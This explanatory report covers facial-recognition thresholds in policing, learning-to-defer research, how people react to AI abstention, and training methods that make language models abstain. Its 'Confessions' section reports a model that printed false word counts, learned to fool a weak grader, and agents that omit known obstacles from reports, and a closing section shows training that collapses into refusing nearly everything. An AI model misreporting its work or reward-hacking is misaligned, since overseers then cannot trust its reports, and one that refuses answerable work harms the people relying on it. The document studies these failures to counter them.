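The checks can fail. In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, after facial recognition wrongly linked him to a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city more than 100 miles away that he had never visited. Police had his photograph on file because they had once mistaken him for a suspect after someone attacked him. He spent ten hours in a cell and said officers laughed at how little he resembled the man in the probe image. Thames Valley Police conceded that bias in the technology may have contributed, but said officers had made their own assessment of the images. Nobody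 has published his similarity score, so it is unclear whether the higher threshold would have prevented the arrest.

In the other case, South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man whom officers had wrongly arrested after he appeared 32nd on a candidate list ranked by resemblance to the suspect. A long list gives an operator more chances to find the right person, but also to settle on a wrong one.

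According to the police chiefs' documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these database searches as of November 2025. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members oversee the forces, said the lack of any known harm was "more by luck than design", according to DIGIT, a technology news site. A wrongly arrested person may never learn that a face search was involved, so the absence of reports is weak evidence that the checks worked.

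The inspectorate's November 2026 report found that some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence, not evidence, and that some acted on matches without making enough further enquiries. Inspectors found excessive reliance on results in only a small number of cases, but patchy records may hide others. According to *Facial recognition technology* (2026) by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, the inspectors found that police did not always log their searches.

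CaraComp also reports the inspectorate's latest count, in which UK police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 and 74% returned at least one possible match. That is higher than the 56% before the threshold change in 2024, but the two figures may not cover the same searches or define a match in the same way, so they don't show that police have lowered the threshold further.

Police have also faced pressure to search more often. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that the inspectorate had earlier called for greater use of facial recognition, and that the police chiefs welcomed the recommendation.

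### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office's new algorithm comes from the company Idemia. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, across a range of thresholds in the laboratory's tests, the algorithm found every person on file and returned no false matches for any group. The algorithm's scores run into the thousands, so its thresholds can't be compared with Cognitec's.

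Updating the old software might have helped sooner. When the laboratory's report came out, the database was running Cognitec's version 5.5, which dates from 2020. The company had by then reached version 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

The Home Office planned to test the Idemia algorithm with police in early 2026 and said it should become operational that year. No published source appears to confirm that searches of the Police National Database have switched to it, and in November 2026 the inspectors still described the database's algorithm as biased. Once the Idemia algorithm is in use, someone will still have to choose its threshold. A force that wants more leads from blurred images could set it below the range in which the laboratory found no false matches.

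British law doesn't currently prevent that. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published in November, the government says it intends to legislate and create an independent oversight body with powers to enforce standards. Those standards could include a minimum threshold or a duty to publish the one in use.

### Live cameras

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people the police want to find. It produces no alert for almost everyone it scans. POST, the UK Parliament's science research office, reports that London's Metropolitan Police received 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, that 2,067 of them were correct, and that the alerts led to 962 arrests. POST gives the threshold for an alert as 0.6.

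Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* quotes the Metropolitan Police as saying that it used a minimum threshold of 0.6, then 0.64 from July 2024, the level the laboratory recommends. South Wales Police also uses 0.64, and its officers must give a full written rationale to lower it. Essex Police set a threshold of 55 on a different supplier's scale. It later paused its cameras to work on the software and its own procedures after two studies of possible bias reached different conclusions.

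The good record of live systems doesn't show that a threshold of 0.6 or 0.64 would suit searches of the national database. The live cameras use software from another company, NEC, whose scores mean something different. They also search far fewer faces. The national database is about 1,900 times as large as the watchlist of 10,000 used in the laboratory's live test.

Live facial recognition makes errors easier to count than database searches do. An officer who stops the wrong person usually finds out within minutes, and forces can publish the number of false alerts beside the number of faces scanned. A false candidate from a database search may go unrecorded when an operator dismisses it. A live error can still be serious for the person involved. In London, officers stopped Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime campaigner, after a false alert and questioned him for more than 20 minutes.

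A live facial recognition system set to avoid false matches may produce very few alerts, which an organisation that counts arrests may find hard to accept. At the port of Holyhead in November 2025, a camera at the 0.64 threshold scanned 2,038 faces over three days and issued no alerts, according to the government's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*. A trial at London railway stations cost £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, but produced one false match and led directly to no arrests (Liang, 2026, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*). When a system issues no alerts, police can't tell from the count alone whether no wanted person walked past or the system missed one. They could estimate how often it misses people by sending volunteers from a test watchlist past the cameras.

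### US immigration arrests

In May 2025 Stephen Miller, a senior White House adviser, said the US administration's goal was at least 3,000 immigration arrests a day. Government lawyers later told a court that immigration officers had no numerical quota. Meanwhile, officers have used Mobile Fortify, a new phone app that compares a person's face with government records.

No published source appears to establish that the goal affected how officers used the app. It may have led them to scan more people or accept weaker matches, but the overlap in time between the goal and the app is not evidence of either effect. A better test would be to compare the number of daily scans, and the scores of the matches officers acted on, before and after May 2025.

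## How reviewers and users respond when an AI abstains

When a system abstains on a case, someone usually has to decide it, so the value of the abstention depends on that person's time and judgement. On the ordinary day in the earlier example, the face-matching program withheld a name for 300 of 1,000 photographs. If human examiners need six minutes per photograph, those 300 take 30 hours. Two examiners with 16 hours between them can either review 160 and leave 140, or review all 300 at 3.2 minutes each.

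Leaving 140 cases unreviewed each day creates a backlog of 700 after five days, more than four days' work for the team. Spending less time on each case hides the shortage, because all 300 reviews are recorded as complete. The manager could also lower the program's threshold until it defers only 160 photographs. The program would then have an unannounced quota of 840 names, set by the staffing level, and about 42 of the 140 extra names would be wrong.

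### Learning to defer

Chow's rule charges the same penalty for every abstention. *Learning to defer* is a branch of selective prediction in which a system learns which cases a person handles better and passes on only those. Let p be the program's chance of being right about a photograph, e the examiner's chance of being wrong about it, and β the cost of asking. The program should defer when

1 − p > e + β.

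*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) assigns a penalty of 1 to an expert's error and 0.1 to most consultations, before rescaling. With these penalties, a program with a 0.70 chance of being right should defer only if the examiner would be wrong less than 20% of the time. An examiner can't meet that threshold on a photograph too blurred for anyone to read. The basic method allows only answering or deferring, so an office also needs a way to return no name.

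Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, give the objective for a team with limited time:

maximize accuracy, subject to deferral rate ≤ r.

Accuracy here covers both the program's answers and the people's, and r is the share of cases the staff can handle, which is 16% for the two examiners. Like a quota, this cap on staff capacity adds a term λ, in this case to the right-hand side of the deferral test.

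When examiners can review only some of the photographs, deferring the least confident cases does not always add the most correct answers. Suppose examiners have time for 160 photographs and would correctly judge 90% of the 200 clearer ones, where the program has a 0.70 chance of being right, but only 55% of the 100 blurrier ones, where its chance is 0.50. Deferring all 100 blurrier photographs and 60 clearer ones would add about 17 correct answers compared with leaving them to the program. Deferring 160 clearer ones would add 32.

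Bondi and colleagues built a system that could defer on pictures from wildlife cameras, most of which contain no animal. It scored each picture from 0 (no animal) to 1 (animal) and deferred when the score fell between two limits. It deferred on about 1% of pictures. It was right on 97.8% of the pictures it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred, so it was good at identifying the pictures it was more likely to get wrong.

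The researchers estimated that people would have to check about 1,000 pictures a month, taking at most three hours, instead of 109,000 pictures taking 302 hours. The 302-hour estimate assumes ten seconds per picture. If easy pictures took one second each, as the researchers allow, checking everything would take about 33 hours, so cutting the work to three hours or less would still save a lot of time.

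### Queues and tired reviewers

A fixed cap on deferrals doesn't account for how many cases are already waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models deferred cases as a queue and penalizes waiting as well as review, so the penalty for deferring grows with the backlog. The system learns the right answer to a deferred case only when an expert reaches it, so a long queue also delays learning.

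Other versions give each reviewer a separate limit. Alves and colleagues (2024) did this using past estimates of each expert's errors. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) instead presents a method that learns what each expert is good at while the system is running. Training can also use up reviewers' time, because standard methods need every expert's answer on every training case, which means 30,000 questions for three experts and 10,000 cases. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) describes a method whose expected number of questions grows roughly with the square root of the number of cases, though this is guaranteed only under favourable conditions.

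Reviewers also become less accurate as they tire. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) trains a deferral policy on a simulated person whose answers become less reliable with fatigue. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* includes a test in which an expert's accuracy drifts between perfect and random. These simulations can show that a method adapts to changes in accuracy, but not how quickly real reviewers tire.

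Most of this research also assumes that people judge a deferred case as they would if no AI were involved. Two experiments have tested that assumption directly.

### Clinicians and missed treatments

In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 259 US clinicians to diagnose and treat patients with acute respiratory failure, using records of real cases. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or none of them. The clinicians judged three patients without AI, then six with an AI model that scored each condition separately.

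The researchers picked out 28 of the model's 135 predictions, and only about 10% of those 28 were correct. They showed these predictions to 125 of the clinicians. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" for those conditions and the model's predictions for the rest. The table compares decisions on the 28 predictions only.

| | No AI | Wrong advice shown | AI abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
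| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Condition present, diagnosis missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Condition present, treatment missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Condition absent, diagnosed anyway | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Condition absent, treated anyway | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Abstaining was better than giving wrong advice, but only because it led to fewer unnecessary diagnoses and treatments. Clinicians missed about as many needed treatments when the AI abstained as when it gave wrong advice. They missed 31% of needed treatments when working unaided and 42% when the AI abstained, a statistically significant increase. Missed diagnoses also rose, from 39% to 46%, but that increase was not statistically significant.

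When the AI gave no prediction for a condition, the clinicians may have assumed the patient didn't have it. They had to pass a check on what deferral meant before they started, so explaining it at the outset was apparently not enough. Or the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention to the other conditions. Clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the AI abstained.

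The study has some weaknesses. The unaided cases always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the increase in missed treatments. The researchers also chose the abstentions by hand, knowing which predictions were wrong, and a real system would choose less well. The clinicians judged the cases in an online survey, with no patients waiting.

### What to tell the reviewer

Bondi and colleagues found that the same kind of message could help. They showed 198 people 80 wildlife pictures that their system had deferred, chosen so that the AI was wrong about half of them. Each picture came with no message, a note that the AI had deferred, the AI's prediction, or both the note and the prediction.

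People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the AI had deferred. The researchers suggest that the deferral message made people concentrate harder. Showing the AI's prediction lowered accuracy on average. On pictures the AI had misjudged, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than chance, compared with 50.6% under the other three messages.

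A deferral message should therefore probably leave out the doubtful answer, at least until the reviewer has made a judgement. This is also a reason not to replace an abstention with a flagged guess when an examiner will look at the case anyway. But Bondi and colleagues doubt that their exact results would apply to other tasks or to people with more expertise. The clinicians' results support that caution, since the clinicians missed more treatments even though they were told of the deferral.

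The experiment also shows how misleading a reviewer's average accuracy can be. Individual volunteers on the original wildlife project were right about 96% of the time across all pictures, while participants in the experiment were right around 60% of the time. The participants were different people and their pictures were unusually hard, but the result suggests that people also find deferred cases difficult.

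### Fewer recommendations for experts

Abstaining can also affect how people treat the advice they do receive. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions. One group received AI advice every time. The other group read that the AI would advise selectively, and the AI withheld advice on two of the first six decisions. Both groups received good advice on the last two, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's choice.

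Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, 38.2% accepted the advice when the AI had always advised, compared with 53.3% when it had sometimes abstained. Among everyone else, the corresponding figures were 73.4% and 68.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the AI always advised, the self-rated experts accepted less of its advice as the session went on, although all of it was sound, a pattern that resembles alert fatigue in hospitals.

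Self-rated experts also reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the higher acceptance to this reduced effort, but they estimate that it accounts for only about 2.3 of the 15 percentage points. The AI abstained at random, which separates the effect of abstaining from that of better advice. Abstaining can therefore make experts more receptive whether or not the system picks the right cases, so higher acceptance is not evidence of a good threshold.

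### Advice on every case

A system that always answers can stop people from abstaining. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI almost always got wrong, so that relying on it would not be a sensible shortcut.

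In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside every question. Some participants also gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing.

| | No AI | AI answer always shown |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer, no payment | 35% | 1% |
| Declined to answer, with payment | 39% | 7% |
| Correct, no payment | 27% | 7% |
| Correct, with payment | 27% | 14% |

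Under this payment rule, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is better than even. Based on the averages in the table, people who saw the AI's answers lost about 6.5 cents a question, while those without AI lost less than a cent. Declining every question would have avoided any loss. In an earlier experiment without payments, access to the AI raised people's average confidence from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

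People who saw the AI's answers also gave fewer correct answers than people relying on memory alone, so the AI's answers displaced knowledge people already had. But the experiments used trivial questions and an AI chosen to fail, so they do not show how people would behave with a system that is usually right, when agreeing with it is often sensible.

In an office with a quota, human review may not prevent a weak recommendation from doing harm. The review works only if the reviewer is willing to conclude that no name should be put forward, and seeing a name may make that less likely.

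### Over-reliance under time pressure

Unlike those experiments, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) put people under a deadline. Pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue, first alone and then with an AI estimate. Estimates on opposite sides of 25% counted as different decisions. In 67 of 560 AI-aided estimates, pathologists switched to the AI's side of that threshold, correcting 29 mistakes and overturning 38 correct judgements.

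Time pressure seems to have made wrong advice more influential. The study measured reliance on a scale where 0 means keeping one's own estimate and 1 means adopting the AI's. When pathologists gave in to wrong advice, their average reliance was 0.58 without time pressure and 0.65 with it. A pathologist who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would move to about 32% without time pressure and 33% with it. Either shift would change the decision, so time pressure added only a modest effect. It had no statistically significant effect on overall accuracy.

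A companion study, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) both found that participants depended significantly more on the AI under time pressure. In the 2026 study, pathologists working alone were less accurate when rushed, and AI help seemed to reduce that loss. The study also concludes that accepting wrong advice was not the main bias. A rushed reviewer may therefore do better with good advice than with none, but have less protection when the advice is wrong. The conditions in both studies were also far milder than those of the 20-second target reviews that Israeli officers described.

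One possible safeguard is to make reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) notes that this has reduced over-reliance in earlier research but slows people down. A team that has already cut its reviews from six minutes to 3.2 would have reason to skip this step.

### How people react to "I'm not sure"

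A system can also express doubt while still giving an answer. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of the participants had help from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. When some of its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

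The search engine hedged at random, so its hedges did not indicate which answers were wrong. Hedging probably helped because the answers were so unreliable that people did better by trusting them less. If the same phrases were added at random to answers from a system that was right 95% of the time, they could make people less accurate.

Small differences in wording can change how people use an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on answers beginning "I don't know, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I would say it's", 64% for "I'm fairly certain it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". People treated answers with the first opening almost as abstentions, though such answers would still count toward a quota. An operator could raise the number of answers people act on by changing the phrasing, without making any answer more accurate.

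### Satisfaction and continued use

People tend to dislike getting no answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 AI responses each. The responses included correct and false answers, and most participants also saw two or four refusals. People were most satisfied with correct answers, then false ones, then refusals. They rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones, so they could partly tell them apart.

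When the system refused twice, giving a short reason, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When it refused four times, the improvement was small and not statistically significant. People also rated the system's other answers as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused.

These ratings support the concern that human raters reward guessing during post-training. However, participants rated responses one at a time rather than choosing between a false answer and a refusal to the same question.

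However, the refusals did not significantly change people's overall rating of the system, including whether they intended to use it again. Only people who strongly disliked uncertainty preferred the system that never refused. They were also worse at telling false answers from correct ones, so a system adjusted to please them would guess most often for the users least able to notice.

Interviews show a similar split. *Learning from AVA* (2026) reports on users of AVA, a research assistant for development policy that replies "I don't know" when its documents don't support an answer. One user found even that reply very useful, and some treated it as a prompt to rephrase the question. If it kept happening, another said, "I'm just going to go and use Google."

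That remark, like the satisfaction scores and the intention to use a system again, is a stated preference. The experiments on clinicians, pathologists, financial decisions and film questions recorded what people did, but only within a single study. None followed people for weeks to see whether they stopped using a system that abstained. The commercial worry that users will leave therefore rests on what people say they would do. An operator could test it by randomly assigning users to a stricter or looser abstention threshold and counting how many in each group still used the system a month later.

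## Training a model to abstain

A developer can make a model more willing to abstain by changing what it gains or loses for a wrong answer in training. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence target between 0 and 1. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

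Answering is therefore better than abstaining only when p is greater than t. Chow's rule leads to the same decision if the penalty for abstaining is 1 − t. When t is 0, as in ordinary grading, wrong answers carry no penalty, so guessing is always better than abstaining.

With t at 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. An answer with a 0.80 chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, and one with a 0.70 chance loses 0.2. On the ordinary day in the face-matching example, the program would return the same 700 names as under Chow's rule. (Kalai and colleagues, who proposed this rule for language models, print a penalty of 2 for this target, but their formula gives 3.)

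### Stating the target in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to include the confidence threshold t, much as the instructions for India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT gave the penalty for a wrong answer. Candidates could use the penalty to work out when a guess was worthwhile.

If a test doesn't state its penalty for wrong answers, no single model can do best at every penalty level, because a heavier penalty favors a more cautious model. Developers would also struggle to agree on one hidden penalty, since the harm from a mistake depends on the application and the user. If the test states the penalty, a model can adapt to each case, even if the chosen penalty is somewhat arbitrary.

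A stated target would also leave a record of production pressure. An operator who wants an answer to every case would have to write a target of 0 into the prompt, where an auditor could find it.

### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

The simplest training method gives the model examples of abstention to imitate. Hanning Zhang and colleagues introduced a well-known version, R-Tuning, in 2024. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds a similar version in three steps for comparison.

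1. They asked the model each training question 256 times.
2. If all 256 answers were wrong, they replaced the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know".
3. They trained the model to reproduce the answers in the edited data.

The table shows how Llama 3.1 8B, trained on a set of factual questions called CRAG, did on the CRAG test questions when given retrieved documents. It includes the reinforcement learning methods described in the next part. The abstention shares are what remains after subtracting the shares of right and wrong answers.

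| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, two reward levels | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, three reward levels | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Adding "I don't know" removed about a quarter of the untrained model's errors and hardly changed its share of right answers. But the labels are based on which questions the model could answer before training, and training can change that.

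Yang and colleagues measured this problem in models that choose between solving a question and delegating it. They let each model attempt every question five times and labelled the question "solve" or "delegate" according to the results. Fine-tuning on the labels alone taught models to judge their ability but also destroyed much of it, leaving on average only 33.7% of their original performance in mathematics and 19.9% in science. Models that also learned to write a reason for each decision kept between 82.6% and 90.5%.

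Reinforcement learning avoided the damage, keeping average performance at about 100% of the original. The model gained 1 point when its decision matched the label and lost 1 point when it did not. Its decisions were also more accurate. For one model on mathematics questions, 87.8% were correct, compared with 79.0% after fine-tuning on reasons written by a stronger model.

### Three reward levels

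TruthRL gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. With these scores, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct.

The earlier example had eight attempts, with one right answer, six wrong ones and one "I don't know". Training favours attempts that score above the average, so it discouraged the abstention when only right answers earned a point. With three levels, the average is (1 − 6)/8 = −0.625, so training encourages the abstention, which scores 0. If six attempts were right and one wrong, the average would be 0.625 and training would discourage the abstention. The model therefore learns to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong, without anyone having to label them in advance.

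As the table shows, adding the third level halved the share of wrong answers, from 39.5% to 19.4%, and reduced the share of right answers by 3.7 percentage points. On a subset of questions that almost no method answered correctly, the TruthRL model abstained on 84.5% and was wrong on 15.5%. The model trained with two levels was wrong on nearly all of them.

Wei and colleagues also tried giving a point for "I don't know" on questions the model had failed in all 256 attempts. This made the results slightly worse, which they attribute to the labels going out of date as the model learned.

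### Training one model for every target

TruthRL uses a fixed penalty, so an office that wants a different target has to train another model. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to teach one model to follow any target. For each training question, they chose a target t at random, stated it in the prompt and applied the matching penalty. But the model abstained about equally often whatever the target, and too often even at a target of 0.

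In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to a routine step in the training method. After subtracting the average reward for a group of attempts, the method divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the group's rewards are. If a group contains six wrong answers and two abstentions, each abstention scores 0.75 points above the average at a target of 0.5, and 6.75 points above it at a target of 0.9. The spread grows in the same proportion, so both figures become 1.73 after the division, and the model gets the same training signal at either target. Most groups contained only one or two distinct rewards, so this happened most of the time.

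He and colleagues removed the division. Without it, the penalty at high targets could be large enough to disrupt training, so they multiplied all rewards by (1 − t)^b and gradually raised b from 0 to 1. Because the multiplier is the same for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, answering still has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when p exceeds t.

A 4-billion-parameter model trained to abstain did so on about 19% of questions at a target of 0.1 and 49% at a target of 0.9, averaged over eight tests. Accuracy among its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the target, but its accuracy at the 0.9 target was still well short of 90%.

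A 30-billion-parameter model did better on most of the tests, but on obscure factual questions from SimpleQA, its accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 37 percentage points. An office can't assume that a model told to be 90% sure will be right 90% of the time, so it still has to measure accuracy on its own cases.

### Rewards for honest confidence

A developer can instead have the model answer every question and state how confident it is, then withhold the doubtful answers later. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to do this with the reward

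R = c − (q − c)².

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The squared term is the *Brier score*, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. At 0.9 confidence, a correct answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. At 0.1 confidence, a wrong answer scores only −0.01.

One might worry that the model would give deliberately wrong answers and correctly report no confidence in them. The first term prevents this. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the average penalty is then p(1 − p). The average reward is

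p − p(1 − p) = p²,

which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. With the Brier score alone, the average reward would be −p(1 − p), and a certainly wrong answer with zero confidence would earn the top score.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions that require facts from two passages. They removed one or both passages from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The table gives accuracy and *calibration error*, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, on those questions and on six other sets.

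| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, plus a second model that rates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Adding the Brier term barely reduced accuracy and produced better confidence estimates than a second model of the same size. The error in those estimates was seven times as large on unfamiliar questions as on familiar ones, but still about half that of the untrained model.

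Wu and colleagues turned to stated confidence after their first method failed, and showed how it relates to the penalty rule. They rescaled the rule so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention earns 2t − 1, where t is the target. They then averaged the reward over every target from 0 to 1, assuming that the model abstains whenever its stated confidence q is below t. The result is the formula that Damani and colleagues used. Training with this formula therefore prepares a model for all targets at once, without choosing one at random for each question.

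A 4-billion-parameter model learned when to abstain by training on mathematics problems alone. On SimpleQA, its calibration error was about the same as that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. A model's ability to judge its own reliability seems partly separate from its factual knowledge, which is good news for offices that can only run small models.

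He and colleagues (2026) compared their stated-target method with the Brier reward on the same 30-billion-parameter model. At equal coverage, the two had similar error rates. The Brier-trained model gave confidence scores to only one decimal place, so raising a threshold from 0.81 to 0.89 would have had no effect. The stated-target model responded to changes as small as 0.01.

### Confessions

An AI agent that has taken a shortcut may have an incentive to hide it, because admitting it could lower the reward for the task. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report its shortcomings in a separate output.

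1. The model completes the task, and the usual grader scores its answer for correctness, helpfulness and other qualities.
2. A system message then asks for a confession. The model lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.
3. A separate grader scores the confession for honesty alone. That score has no effect on the reward for the answer.

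In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model printed "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence although the counts were wrong, then reported in its confession that it had not met the requirement. Willison (2026) quotes four OpenAI researchers who compare the method to an "anonymous tip line" that pays wrongdoers for turning themselves in and lets them keep the proceeds of the crime.

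Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases on average. That percentage includes cases where the model behaved well. If it had misbehaved in half of all cases, it would have failed to confess about 9% of its violations. OpenAI says most failures to confess came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realize it had made a mistake.

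OpenAI also trained a model with a weak grader. The model learned to fool the grader in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate, probably because admitting the trick was easier than inventing a convincing denial. The experiments were small, and OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept.

A confession flags a recommendation but doesn't withhold it, so the recommendation still counts toward a quota. An operator has to request the confession, and someone has to read it before acting on the recommendation. Confessions could help with agents that leave known obstacles out of their reports, as the GPT-6.2 models do. They would help less with a model that makes an honest mistake.

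### Trained abstention against a threshold

Instead of training a model to abstain, an office could withhold any answer whose confidence score falls below a threshold. To find out which approach abstains better, it has to compare them at the same coverage, which is the share of questions answered. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, from October 2026, gives an example of how other comparisons mislead. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while a second answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first model ranks higher if the measure is fewest wrong answers (0.05% of all questions against 8%), but the second ranks higher if it is most right answers (72% against 4.95%). Neither ranking shows which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also be 99% accurate on the 5% of questions where it is most confident.

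At equal coverage, one method can make fewer errors than another only by giving better answers or by withholding more of the wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong, and a threshold withholds 30 answers, 20 of them wrong. That leaves 10 errors in 70 answers, or 14.3%. If a trained model also withholds 30 answers, 20 of them wrong, but has learned to correct five of the other errors, it makes five errors in 70, or 7.1%. Its error rate is half as high, even though it is no better at withholding wrong answers.

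The researchers found much the same pattern in practice when they tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. The original model would have given wrong answers to 84.3% of the questions on which TruthRL abstained. A threshold based on semantic entropy did just as well at choosing when to abstain, at 84.6%, so TruthRL's lower error rate came from better answers.

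They therefore trained the models only for accuracy and added a confidence threshold afterwards. The confidence score came from a probe of the model's internal values, trained to predict whether the model's answer was right. The table shows error rates among the answers given, averaged over the nine combinations of model and question set. UCPO is a 2026 method that adjusts the value of abstaining during training. Each row uses a different coverage, set by the trained method, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

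| Trained method | Its error rate | Original model with entropy threshold | Accuracy-trained model with probe threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

Even the original models with a threshold beat R-Tuning and UCPO. The accuracy-trained models had lower error rates than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, which covered three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining. Their average advantage came entirely from the one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. On the other two models, TruthRL was ahead by 0.3 percentage points on average.

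The threshold has a clearer advantage in control, because an office can change it in seconds, while changing TruthRL's coverage requires retraining, which may not work. Giving an abstention the same reward as an error (−1) left coverage near 100%. Raising the abstention reward to −0.9 made coverage drop sharply, but raising it further to 0 made little difference. The division by the standard deviation could explain this, because it makes a reward gap of 0.1 count as much as a gap of 1 in a group of wrong answers and abstentions. Wei and colleagues had more success on CRAG, where raising the abstention reward from −0.5 to 0.5 increased abstention from 15.4% to 33.7%.

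Accuracy training and a threshold are probably the better choice for an office that can fit a probe to cases with known answers. The evidence covers small models and short factual questions, but not agents, whose uncertainty may be about a missing file or a failed step rather than a single answer that a probe can score.

### Training that ends in silence

A penalty for errors can teach a model to abstain on almost everything. Suppose half the training questions have a 0.9 chance of a right answer and half have a 0.2 chance, with t at 0.75. On average per question, answering everything loses 0.8 points, answering only the easy half earns 0.3, and answering nothing earns 0.

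A model that starts by answering every question can reduce its penalties fastest by becoming less likely to answer any question, including easy ones. Once it rarely answers, it makes few attempts from which it could learn that answering easy questions earns reward. Its average reward has still risen from −0.8 to 0, so a developer watching that average would see steady improvement.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* that this can happen under certain conditions, and then produced it in a real model. The "KL anchor" is the usual penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour. Its pull fades along with the reward signal as the chance of answering approaches zero, so developers may not be able to rely on it to bring the model back.

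Researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mixture of easy and hard questions and tested it on 500 easy ones. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control experiment, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter model's probability of answering also collapsed, and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

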